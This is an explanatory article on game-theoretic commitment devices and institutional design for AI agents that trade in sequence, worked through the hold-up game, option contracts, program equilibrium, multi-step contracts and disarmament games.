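# Commitment devices and institutions for AI agents that act in sequence

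## How step-by-step choice can leave everyone worse off

A commitment device is anything that removes an agent's later options, or changes what the agent gains or loses by taking them, so that others can rely on what the agent will do. Examples include a deposit that a buyer forfeits by walking away and a contract that a court can enforce. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such devices in the 1950s as a bargaining tactic, since a negotiator can sometimes gain by visibly giving up choices. The same idea now matters for AI agents, which are software systems, today usually built on a language model, that send offers, write code or make payments on behalf of a person or organisation, called their principal.

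AI agents often act in turn when they deal with one another. An agent that moves early has to predict how the later movers will treat it. If the later movers cannot commit in advance to how they will act, the early mover may reasonably refuse to take a step that would have left everyone better off. A small example from economics shows how this happens.

### The hold-up game

An equipment seller can adapt one unit to a particular buyer's needs at a cost of 8, in thousands of dollars. The unit is worth 10 to the buyer as it stands and 22 after adaptation, and nobody else wants it in either form. The buyer sees whether the seller adapted the unit and then names a whole-number price. The seller accepts that price or rejects it.

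The numbers come from a laboratory study with 960 participants, Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (2011). Yao, Yang and colleagues have since had language models play the game, in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Economists call the general situation hold-up. It arises when a trading partner can seize part of the return on an investment that an agent has made specifically for that relationship (Che and Sákovics, *The Hold-up Problem*).

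This example depends heavily on the assumption that the buyer can see whether the seller adapted the unit, but no court can verify it. So the two cannot sign a contract that sets a price of 11 if the unit is adapted and nothing otherwise.

This is a sequential game, meaning that agents move in turn and later movers see some or all of the earlier moves. A game tree is the standard way to draw one. In the definition that Apt and Simon (2022) give in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, each branching point belongs to one player, each branch is a possible move, and each end point carries a payoff for every player. The hold-up tree has three layers (adapt or not, the price, accept or reject), and with a price of p its end points look like this:

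| Seller's first move | Seller's answer to p | Seller gets | Buyer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt | Accept | p − 8 | 22 − p | 14 |
| Adapt | Reject | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Do not adapt | Accept | p | 10 − p | 10 |
| Do not adapt | Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A best response is the move that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. Backward induction solves the tree by finding best responses from the end back to the start. It begins at a branching point whose moves all lead straight to end points, and selects the move with the highest payoff for the agent choosing there. That branching point then becomes an end point with the resulting payoffs, and the process repeats until only the start is left.

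If the seller has adapted and is offered a price p, accepting leaves it with p − 8 and rejecting leaves it with −8. It therefore does better by accepting any positive price, and is indifferent at a price of 0. The cost of 8 doesn't affect the choice because the seller has already spent the money.

The buyer can predict that the seller will take a tiny price for either unit, so it has no reason to offer more for the adapted unit than for the plain one. It offers 0 if it expects the seller to accept 0, and 1 if it expects the seller to turn down 0.

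The seller therefore does not adapt the unit, because adapting it leads to a payoff of −8 or −7, while leaving it alone leads to 0 or 1. The buyer then buys a plain unit for almost nothing, and the payoffs are about 0 for the seller and 10 for the buyer.

This procedure finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that are best responses to each other from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Apt and Simon prove that in a finite game of this kind, backward induction finds all such equilibria and nothing else. This game has four because of the tie at 0. They differ only in whether the price would be 0 or 1 after each first move, and the seller declines to adapt in all of them.

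The phrase "from every point" matters because subgame perfection exists to rule out equilibria that rest on threats that aren't credible. For example, the seller could announce that it will adapt and then reject any offer below 11. If the buyer believes this, its best response to an adapted unit is to offer exactly 11, and neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a weaker and more familiar concept than subgame perfection. But the threat isn't credible, because if the buyer offered 1 anyway, the seller would lose 8 by rejecting and only 7 by accepting, so it would accept.

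### What the players lose

The solution, with payoffs (0, 10), is worse for both sides than another end point of the same tree. If the seller adapts and the sale goes through at 11, the payoffs are (3, 11). Any whole-number price from 9 to 11 would make both sides better off than the solution does. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off, so (0, 10) is not Pareto-efficient.

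Total surplus, the sum of all the agents' payoffs, gives a similar result. It is 14 with adaptation and 10 without, so the pair loses 4 when the seller doesn't adapt. But the two measures can give different results. If the seller adapts and then sells for nothing, the payoffs are (−8, 22). Total surplus is still 14 and the outcome is Pareto-efficient, but the seller would have done better not to take part. A remedy that raises total surplus therefore need not be acceptable to every agent.

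People do not follow the prediction closely. In the version of the Hoppe and Schmitz experiment without a contract, sellers invested in 22 of 53 pairs, although the prediction was that none would. The last two moves of the game amount to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Apt and Simon note that people often depart from equilibrium in that game too.

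The outcome also depends on when agents can invest. *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, by Che and Sákovics, finds that hold-up need not cause underinvestment if the parties can keep investing until they agree on terms and are patient enough. So (0, 10) is what to expect from agents that care only about their own payoff, reason to the end of the tree and get one chance to invest. Whether AI agents fit that description has to be tested.

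### Greedy choice and step-by-step choice

Someone who calls the seller myopic could mean either of two quite different failings, and which remedies could work depends on the failing.

A greedy agent picks the move with the highest immediate payoff and does not look ahead. Adapting costs a greedy seller 8 now and doing nothing costs 0, so the seller does nothing and never considers the buyer.

The seller in the solution above knew that an adapted unit is worth 22 and that a sale at 11 would suit both sides. It still declined because, under step-by-step choice, each agent chooses afresh at each move, so the buyer could not commit to its later offer. More foresight would not help, since it would only make the seller surer that the buyer will pay almost nothing.

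In this game the two kinds of seller behave identically, so watching one refuse to adapt does not reveal which kind it is. They behave differently if the seller names the price instead of the buyer. A seller that looks ahead then adapts, asks for about 22 and keeps about 14 after paying the 8 that adapting costs, compared with about 10 for a plain unit. The greedy seller still refuses to adapt because of the cost.

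The remedy for greedy choice is better planning, through a longer horizon, more reasoning before each move, or training that rewards the final result instead of the next step. A binding promise from the buyer does not help if the seller is greedy, because the seller weighs only the immediate cost and ignores even a guaranteed 11 later. The remedy for step-by-step choice is to change what the buyer will want to do, or be able to do, once the seller has spent its money. A device could bind the buyer, new rules could reassign the right to name the price, the prospect of future business could discourage the buyer from exploiting the seller, or the buyer could be the kind of agent that would not do so even on the last move.

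In longer games, players who foresee every move can still both end up much worse off. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or continue. In the six-move version that Apt and Simon solve, stopping at once pays the first player 1 and the second 0, while continuing to the end pays them 6 and 5. But at the last move, the second player gets 6 by stopping and only 5 by continuing, so it would stop and leave the first player with 4. The first player foresees this and would rather stop one move earlier for 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so the first player stops immediately, and each player gets 5 less than if both had continued to the end. Apt and Simon add that some people take this odd result as a reason to doubt the equilibrium concept.

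### Why a promise changes nothing, and what would

Suppose the buyer in the hold-up game first promises to pay 11 if the seller adapts the unit. Both sides would gain if the seller could believe the promise, but it doesn't change any of the payoffs that follow. Once the seller has spent 8 on adapting the unit, the buyer gets 11 by keeping its word and 21 or 22 by breaking it. The seller can work this out in advance, so it has no reason to believe the promise. At most, the promise could settle the tie between a price of 0 and a price of 1, and neither covers the seller's cost of 8.

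In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) uses this game as an example of a problem that better communication does not solve, because both players already know everything about the game. They could solve it with a conditional commitment, which is a binding rule that makes an agent's move depend on what others do or commit to. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other will prefer to cooperate as well.

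*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. A soft device could charge the buyer a penalty of 12 whenever it pays less than 11 for an adapted unit. Breaking its word would then bring the buyer at most 22 − 12 = 10, while keeping it would bring 11, so it pays 11. A hard device would remove every price below 11 from the buyer's options once the seller has adapted. With either device, the seller can count on 11, so it adapts, and the payoffs are (3, 11).

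The commitment in that example works only under two conditions. First, the seller has to know about the device and believe in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that the one who made it will follow through, and a penalty the seller has never heard of would not change its choice. Second, the commitment has to depend on the adaptation. If the buyer binds itself to pay 11 no matter what, the seller collects 11 for a plain unit and the buyer is left with −1. Since no court can check the adaptation, making the price depend on it is difficult. One way is an option contract, which gives the buyer a right to buy at a set price.

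An institution is broader than a device. It is the set of rules that determine who may move, when, with what information and with what consequences. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls these "the rules of the game", a phrase borrowed from economics and political science. Letting the seller name the price would be an institutional change. Credit cards and consumer protection law are everyday institutions that address a buyer's fear of faulty goods or a seller's fear of not getting paid. Devices and institutions overlap, since a contract is a device that usually needs a court, which is an institution, to enforce it.

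### The same structure among AI agents

Procurement is the closest match. Yao and colleagues expect that firms may delegate buying and selling to language-model agents with instructions to maximise profit. In one of their scenarios, a supplier adapts a seawater treatment unit to fit the filter collars in an aquarium's tank walls. Suppose the supplier's agent answers an enquiry, then approves the custom engineering, and only then settles the price with the aquarium's agent. If the aquarium's agent aims only to pay as little as possible, it will make a very low offer at the last stage. The supplier's agent expects this and quotes for the standard unit, though both principals would have preferred the custom one.

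Agents that work before they get paid face the same problem. Suppose one agent asks another to clean a dataset and convert it to an in-house format. The worker uses its computing budget to produce a file that is useless to anyone else, and the client decides what to pay when the file is delivered. The worker could withhold the file until it is paid, but that mostly shifts the risk to the client, which would have to pay before inspecting the file and could receive rubbish.

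Human contractors face similar problems and rely on courts and their reputations. AI agents may have less to rely on, because it is hard to hold an agent to a commitment when its deployer can easily delete it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that people can deploy agents remotely and easily create or destroy them, which is one reason why such agents may attract little trust by default.

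### Four positions

Some researchers would address this by letting agents bind themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for commitment devices and describes software as the most promising kind in the short term, such as smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. Others would change the rules so that the agent able to spoil a deal no longer makes the last unconstrained choice.

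A more relaxed view is that repetition will often be enough, because an agent that expects to trade again has a reputation to protect. Another is that developers can build agents that choose differently in the first place. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the power to commit is itself "dual-use", because an agent that can bind itself to pay can also bind itself to punish, and it may be unable to back down when the commitment turns out to be a mistake.

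## The case for letting agents bind themselves

Agents sometimes fail to cooperate because they know too little about one another, and better communication can fix that. But in the hold-up game, both sides know every payoff and the seller still doesn't adapt the unit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites work in political science which holds that rational agents fail to cooperate only if they lack information or cannot make credible threats and promises. If that is right, agents that reason and communicate better will solve the information problems but not the commitment problems.

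A player can give up choices before a game starts by handing its move to a representative with irreversible instructions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) traces this idea to Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. People already use lawyers, sales staff and sports agents in this way, and an AI agent could use a program. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists smart contracts, cryptographic protocols and trusted hardware as ways to make binding promises without a central authority, including promises that depend on later events.

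Another advantage is that commitment is voluntary. In most of the models below, an agent that sees no benefit in binding itself can play the game without committing, although it can't always stop the others from binding themselves.

### An option to buy

Suppose the buyer and seller sign a contract before the seller decides whether to adapt the unit. The contract gives the buyer the option to buy the unit at price K. Assume for now that neither side can renegotiate, so there is no sale if the buyer doesn't use the option.

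A court can enforce this contract without knowing whether the seller adapted anything. It only has to check that the buyer paid K and received the unit. The price still depends on the adaptation, because the buyer will use the option only if it values the unit at more than K.

| Option price | What the buyer does | Seller's best move | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Buys either unit | Do not adapt | K | 10 − K |
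| Between 10 and 12 | Buys only an adapted unit | Adapt | K − 8 | 22 − K, which is more than 10 |
| From 12 to just under 22 | Buys only an adapted unit | Adapt | K − 8 | 22 − K, which is 10 or less |
| Above 22 | Buys neither unit | Do not adapt | 0 | 0 |

At any price K between 10 and 22, a seller that looks ahead will adapt, because it then gets K − 8, which is more than 2, while a plain unit would go unsold. The buyer gets about 10 with no contract, so it gains from signing only if K is below 12. The only whole-number price that meets both conditions is 11, with payoffs of (3, 11). A higher price could work if the seller paid a fee on signing. With K at 16 and a fee of 5, the payoffs are again (3, 11).

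The outcome changes if the buyer can renegotiate, meaning that the parties can later replace an agreed term with one they then prefer. Suppose K is 11 and the seller has adapted the unit. The buyer lets the option lapse and offers 1 instead. Nobody else wants the unit, so the seller accepts and loses 7 rather than 8, while the buyer gets 21 rather than 11. A seller that foresees this doesn't adapt, and the payoffs go back to about (0, 10). Preventing this is awkward, because the contract would have to block a sale at 1 that both sides prefer to no sale once the option has lapsed.

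Whether the option works depends on the order of moves. If it stays open while the buyer makes its new offer, the seller can refuse an offer of 1, knowing the buyer will then pay 11 rather than leave with nothing. The option fails only if the buyer can give it up permanently and still make one last offer.

A greedy seller still would not adapt the unit at any K, since it looks only at the immediate cost.

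### Kinds of commitment

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* calls a commitment unilateral if one agent can make it alone and multilateral if several agents have to consent. The paper also distinguishes unconditional commitments, which fix an action in advance, from conditional ones, in which the action depends on something else.

A large firm that adopts a technical standard before anyone else makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment. This is the easiest kind to make, since any action that is hard to reverse will do. A retailer that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor makes a unilateral, conditional commitment. Kalai and colleagues, who give this example, note that such promises can hurt customers by leading every seller to charge the monopoly price. Legal contracts are usually multilateral and conditional, and the option contract is an example.

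The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a less direct example of a multilateral, unconditional commitment. Each participating US state unilaterally binds itself to give all its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same. Once enough states have joined, the effect is the same as if they had all bound themselves together unconditionally.

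Conditional commitments are harder to build because the agent has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act, but they can also achieve more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that commits to cooperate no matter what invites the other to defect. In a sequential game, however, a commitment about a later move is already conditional. If the buyer fixes what it will pay at the point in the game that follows adaptation, the commitment takes effect only if the seller adapts.

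### Committing first, and committing to pay

The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg argued that one of two competing firms gains if it can commit to a production quantity before the other chooses. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and the followers observe it and choose their best responses. If the game has several stages, the leader's strategy is a plan with a move for every point at which it might have to act.

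Suppose the buyer leads in the hold-up game and a device can commit it to different prices for adapted and plain units. The buyer's best whole-number plan is to pay 9 for an adapted unit and 0 for a plain one. The seller then gets 1 by adapting and 0 by not adapting, so it adapts, and the payoffs are (1, 13). If the seller leads instead, it can commit to adapt the unit and refuse any price below 21. The buyer's best response is to pay 21, and the payoffs are (13, 1).

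Whichever side leads, the seller adapts the unit and total surplus rises from 10 to 14. But when the seller leads, the buyer gets only 1, down from 10 when neither side can commit.

Leaders can also commit to randomising over actions with set probabilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, point out that a leader who can do this always gets at least as much as in its best Nash equilibrium of the original game. A leader limited to fixed actions has no such guarantee. Randomising helps only if the followers know the probabilities but must choose before they see which action came up.

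Kalai and colleagues mention a disagreement about whether a commitment can matter if the followers don't see it. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that unobserved delegation cannot really change the equilibrium. Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it can change payoffs drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria.

An agent can also commit to pay others depending on the outcome. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −2. If each player commits to pay the other 1 whenever it alone defects, both become indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If the payment is 1.5, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, because a lone defector gets −0.5 instead of the 0 from mutual cooperation,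 and a lone cooperator gets −0.5 instead of the −1 from mutual defection.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld combine payments with Stackelberg commitment. In their opening example the leader chooses between Top and Bottom, and the follower chooses between Left, Middle and Right. The leader's payoff comes first:

| Follower's move | Payoffs if the leader plays Top | Payoffs if the leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
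| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bottom always gives the leader more than Top, so without commitments the players end up at Bottom and Middle, where the leader gets 0 and the follower gets 2. To get the follower to play Left, the leader commits to play Top a third of the time and Bottom two thirds of the time, and to pay the follower 1 whenever the outcome is Bottom and Left. Each of the follower's three moves now gives it 2/3 on average. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the follower breaks this tie in the leader's favour by playing Left, which gives the leader 1/3 on average instead of 0. A slightly larger payment would remove the tie.

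In this game, however, the commitment that is best for the leader lowers the follower's payoff from 2 to 2/3 and total surplus from 2 to 1. The case for commitment devices therefore can't rest only on the fact that an agent with one will want to use it.

Finding the best commitment can also be hard. With two players and no private information, a computer can do it efficiently. With three or more players, the problem is NP-hard if only the leader commits, so no known method stays fast as the game grows. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this even for a leader that has a single action and chooses only its payments.

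### Commitments that depend on other commitments

When both sides make conditional commitments, it can be impossible to keep both. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. They solve this by letting a commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting move. Each advertisement must then fix a price for every advertisement the competitor could have placed.

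They illustrate this with a divorce that has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can act in person or hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching because the other's lawyer would then be aggressive.

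The commitment folk theorem extends this to every finite game between two players. Kalai and colleagues construct a set of voluntary devices with which the players can reach any individually rational payoffs in some Nash equilibrium. Individually rational means that each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. Game theorists had long known that players can reach these payoffs by playing a game repeatedly, but with the right devices they need to play it only once.

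Some of these payoffs require a lottery, for instance when two players want an equal chance at one indivisible item. The players can run the lottery themselves. Each writes 1 or 2 and seals it in an envelope, and the contract gives the item to one of them if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. A player who picks at random gets an even chance whatever the other writes.

The theorem describes the outcomes players can reach, but it does not guarantee that they will reach a good one. In the divorce, hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, because neither spouse gains by switching to a flexible lawyer when the other has a tough one. In the hold-up game, the theorem covers every split of the 14 that leaves neither side below 0, but it also covers no trade at all. Kalai and colleagues think players will often settle on an outcome by talking, as a buyer and seller in an estate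 agent's office can discuss which of perhaps hundreds of contracts to sign. They also concede that their devices are mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart in real life.

Computer programs might be such a counterpart. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium, each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code and then chooses a move. A program that cooperates only with copies of itself can sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz's result covers fewer payoffs than the commitment folk theorem because his players randomise separately. In one game that Kalai and colleagues analyse, the highest equal payoffs are 3⅛ each with Tennenholtz's programs and 5 each with their own commitment devices.

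All this depends on each program reading the other correctly. If a program looks for an exact copy of itself, renaming a variable is enough to end cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. If there is a proof of the statement "both cooperate", each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true. The FairBots can prove this conditional claim. Under Löb's theorem, any system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so the FairBots can prove that both cooperate.

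No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, so FairBot will sometimes fail to find a proof even when the other program would cooperate. Agents built on neural networks are even harder to predict, because their behaviour comes from millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to read it. They tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where the agents mostly want the same thing. The results therefore provide little evidence about how this approach would work against an opponent with a reason to write misleading code.

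Private information limits what commitments can achieve. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the folk theorem to players with private information, but the reachable payoffs must then be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody gains by misrepresenting what they know. In some trading problems, no incentive-compatible outcome is fully efficient. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which players can overcome this limit if they can reveal information conditionally, but not if they can only reveal it unconditionally. For instance, a buyer's agent might disclose its true budget only to a seller's program that has committed not to raise the price in response.

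### Contracts over many steps

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) study commitments to pay in Markov games, where agents act over many steps and their joint actions determine both their rewards and the next state of the world. Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that sets payments between the agents, and the others accept or reject it. Christoffersen et al. prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is then socially optimal if the agents observe the game fully and the space of possible contracts is rich enough. This result is much stronger than the folk theorem, which guarantees only that some equilibrium is good.

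The hold-up game illustrates why it might hold. The agent that proposes a contract has to leave the other at least as well off as it would be with no contract, and it keeps the rest, so it gains most by making the total as large as possible. A buyer would offer just over 8 for an adapted unit, which leaves the seller slightly above 0 and the buyer with nearly 14. A seller would ask just under 12, which leaves the buyer slightly above 10 and the seller with nearly 4. The total is 14 in both cases. Because the other agent can refuse, neither proposer can push it below its no-contract payoff, as the seller did when it was Stackelberg leader and left the buyer with 1.

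The condition about the space of contracts is demanding. In the hold-up game, these contracts would have to make the payment depend on whether the seller adapted the unit, which no court can verify. The condition is easier to meet for some work between AI agents. If one agent converts a dataset for another, a program can test whether the file has the right format and release the payment if it does. It would be much harder to write a test for whether the worker made sensible choices about doubtful entries.

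An optimal equilibrium is also of little use if agents never find it. Christoffersen and colleagues added contracts to several social dilemmas and trained agents on them with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error from rewards. They discuss practical difficulties with learning to use contracts and propose a dedicated training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, that leads to high-welfare outcomes. This suggests that agents offered contracts may not learn to use them well through ordinary training.

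### More than two agents

Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Sequential Commitment Games*, ask what voluntary commitments can achieve when their enforcer knows the game tree but not the payoffs. The enforcer goes through the decision points in a fixed order. At each one, the player who would move there can commit to a move or decline, and everybody sees the choice. The players then play the game, and the enforcer holds them to their commitments.

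With two players, this works well if the enforcer completes one branch at a time and comes to each branching point only after all the points below it. Arieli and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcome is then Pareto-efficient for any payoffs without ties of the kind found in the hold-up game. In the six-move centipede game, for example, the second player would commit to continue at the last move and take 5 instead of 6. That gives the first player a reason to keep going, so the first player ends with 6 instead of 1 and the second with 5 instead of 0.

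An efficient outcome can still leave one player worse off. In the hold-up game, this order lets the seller commit first to refusing anything below 20 for an adapted unit and anything below 9 for a plain one. The buyer then does best to pay 20 for the adapted unit, which leaves the buyer with 2, compared with about 10 if nobody could commit.

With four players, the outcome may not even be efficient. Arieli and colleagues construct a game in which all four players could get 3 each, but the commitment stage leads them to 1 each. One player, C, decides early on whether a certain branch will give everyone 3 or everyone 1. C would prefer 3, but it also has a threat that keeps another player, D, from committing to an outcome that is good for D but makes C lose 3. The threat works only if the first mover in the game finds C's branch unattractive. If the branch gave everyone 3, the first mover would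 take it rather than go along with C's threat, and the threat would no longer deter D. So C commits to 1 each to keep its threat effective.

A different order of commitments might work in that game, but Arieli and colleagues also describe a larger tree with four players for which every order fails for some set of payoffs. They leave the case of three players open. They also find that commitments work for any number of players in one class of games, those like the centipede, where each mover either ends the game or passes it on.

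Xiong (2018) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion for any number of players in *Commitment Design*, a draft he labels preliminary and incomplete. His protocol has a fixed number of negotiating rounds. In each round, the players take turns announcing a complete plan for the game, then vote on the whole set of plans. The plans become binding if everyone votes yes. Otherwise the players go to the next round, or play the game without commitments if that was the last round.

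The proof relies on the veto, which lets any player reject the first round's plans and get what it would have got with one round fewer. Extra rounds therefore never hurt anyone. If the outcome with one round fewer is inefficient, there are plans that everyone prefers to it, and Xiong shows that the extra round then leaves every player strictly better off. Payoffs can't keep rising in a finite game, so the outcome must be efficient with enough rounds, and one more round than the number of possible outcomes is always enough. The hold-up game with prices from 0 to 22 has 48 outcomes, so it would need at most 49 rounds. Because this game has ties, Xiong's result would guarantee only that some of its equilibria are efficient.

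Xiong's result is compatible with the impossibility result because the two concern different kinds of commitment. Arieli and colleagues let each player bind itself at one branching point at a time, without the others' consent. Xiong's plans cover the whole game and take effect only if everyone consents. For groups of four or more, the case for multilateral commitment agreements is therefore much stronger than the case for unilateral commitment devices.

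Those agreements require every player to specify a move for every situation that could arise, and whoever enforces them must be able to impose a penalty for breaking a plan that is worse for each player than any outcome of the game. Xiong's main results also assume that players can see all earlier moves. When they can't, one of his solutions is to impose the penalty on everyone if the last round ends without agreement. An agent can then no longer refuse to commit and play the game as it stands.

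## The case for redesigning the moves and the rules

The devices described so far work only if agents are willing and able to bind themselves. A designer can instead change the game, not the agents, so that ordinary best responses lead to a better outcome. In the hold-up game, for example, if the marketplace let the seller name the price, the seller would adapt the unit without a promise from anyone. The designer could be a marketplace operator, a stock exchange or the company whose platform the agents use.

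The main advantage of redesigning the moves and the rules is that it works with agents the designer knows little about. The designer only has to assume that each agent will pursue its own payoff, and doesn't have to inspect the agents' code or trust what they say.

### Removing moves

Taking options away from an agent can help it if its own later choices are the problem. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies a planner that gives the current step b times as much weight as any later step, with b greater than 1. A "sophisticated" planner knows that it will have the same bias at every later step, so it plays a sequential game against its future selves.

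Suppose b is 2 and the planner can collect only one reward. The reward starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 with each step, giving 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 and 13.03. At the fourth step, taking 6.86 immediately counts as 13.72, so the planner would rather stop than wait for 13.03. At the third step it can predict this, so it compares 7.22 (twice 3.61) with 6.86 and would stop there instead. The same reasoning applies back to the first step, where the planner takes 1.

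The loss grows exponentially with the length of the task. With eleven steps, the last reward would be about 613, and the planner would still take 1. A naive planner, which wrongly expects its later selves to be unbiased, does better here because it waits until the fourth step and collects 6.86. The ranking can reverse when the goal is to minimize cost. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated planner's cost is never more than b times the lowest possible, while a naive planner's can be exponentially higher.

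In the five-step example, a designer only has to delete the option of stopping at the fourth step. The planner then knows that waiting at the third step leads to 13.03, which beats 7.22, and it waits at every earlier step for the same reason. A greedy agent would still take the 1 at the start unless the designer deleted every early exit.

A deadline also removes the option of doing the task later. In another of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, b is again 2 and the planner earns a reward for finishing a two-stage task. The first stage costs 3. The second costs 3 if the planner does it at once and 5 if it postpones. The planner completes the task for a reward of 9 or 11, but refuses to start for a reward of 10.

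A planner to whom costs feel twice as large when they are due may complete a task for a reward of 9 but refuse to start it for a reward of 10. Each of the task's two stages costs 3, but postponing the second raises its cost to 5. With a reward of 9, a planner that postponed would never finish, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10 when it was due. It therefore does the second stage at once, and at the start the whole task feels like 6 + 3 = 9, which is just worth it. With a reward of 10, the planner would still finish after postponing, and it would choose to postpone because 3 now feels like 6, which is worse than 5 later. It expects this at the start, when the task feels like 6 + 5 = 11, so it doesn't begin. A deadline that rules out postponing makes any reward of 9 or more sufficient, so it is a better remedy than a small increase in the reward.

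Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a result for any task with n decision points, where n is greater than b. For any number k above 2, a designer can guarantee the planner at least 1/nᵏ of the best possible reward by removing at most a fraction 2/k of the moves. The designer finds a range of reward sizes that contains few moves and deletes those moves, except any on the best path. The planner's bias is too weak to carry it across the resulting gap in rewards.

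The guarantee greatly improves on an exponential loss, but it is still weak. With n = 100 decision points and b = 2, the planner might get only about one part in 10²⁹ of the best reward. Removing a fifth of the moves raises the guarantee to one part in 10²⁰. Adding moves can work much better. If the designer adds shortcuts that carry no reward but lead directly to later points, the planner can get at least 1/(bn) of the best reward, or 1/200 here.

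Removing moves is harder when two agents have to do it, because whoever gives up an option first may be exposed. Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, study players who take turns permanently giving up options before they play. They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has a third move, called Painful. The two players, Row and Column, face the same payoffs, so the table lists only what one of them gets:

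| Player's own move | If the other cooperates | If the other defects | If the other plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Painful | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Without disarmament, both players defect and get 1 each. If Row gives up Defect but Column keeps it, Column will defect and Row's best response is Painful, so both get 0.5. Column does better by giving up Defect too, because cooperating is then the best move for both and each gets 3.

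Cooperation here depends on Painful, a move that neither player ends up using. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can't respond with Painful, so Column would keep Defect and collect 4. Row can foresee this and never disarms. A designer who removed Painful because it looked purely destructive would also remove the players' route to cooperation.

In practice, an agent is more likely to give up a resource than a single strategy. In *Disarmament Games with Resources* (2018), Deng and Conitzer give each of two players two weapons, x and y. Using x gives the user 1 and takes 2 from the opponent, while using y only takes 2 from the opponent. Without disarmament, both players use x and end up with −1 each. They can reach 0 each if player 0 gives up x, player 1 then gives up both weapons, and player 0 then gives up y. Player 0 has to keep y until player 1 has disarmed, because if player 1 kept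 x and used it, player 0 could use y in return and leave player 1 with −1.

That threat is credible because using y doesn't lower player 0's payoff. Deng and Conitzer acknowledge that some of the equilibria in their 2017 paper may depend on threats that aren't credible, and that there is always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms. Finding a good sequence of disarmament steps can also be hard. In both papers, deciding whether disarmament can lead to a given outcome is NP-complete when players can only give up whole strategies or whole resources.

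An advantage of disarmament is that others can check it afterward just by seeing whether an agent used a move it had given up. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for disarmament that is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes no player worse off however they would have played the original game. Deciding whether a game has such disarmament is again NP-complete.

### Splitting moves

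A designer can make a tempting move smaller instead of removing it. Suppose agents A and B want to swap ten units each. Each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, so a full swap gives each agent a net gain of 20 − 10 = 10.

If A hands over all ten units first, B saves 10 by keeping its own, which leaves B with 20 and A with −10. A can predict this, so it doesn't trade and both get 0. A deposit of more than 10 solves the problem if B forfeits it for failing to deliver.

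Now suppose they swap one unit at a time, with A going first in each of ten steps. If B fails to deliver, the exchange stops and B loses its deposit. At the last step B saves 1 by keeping its unit, so any deposit above 1 makes it deliver. At earlier steps B has less reason to cheat, because it would also lose the gains from the remaining steps. A needs no deposit, since it gets back a unit worth 2 for each one it hands over.

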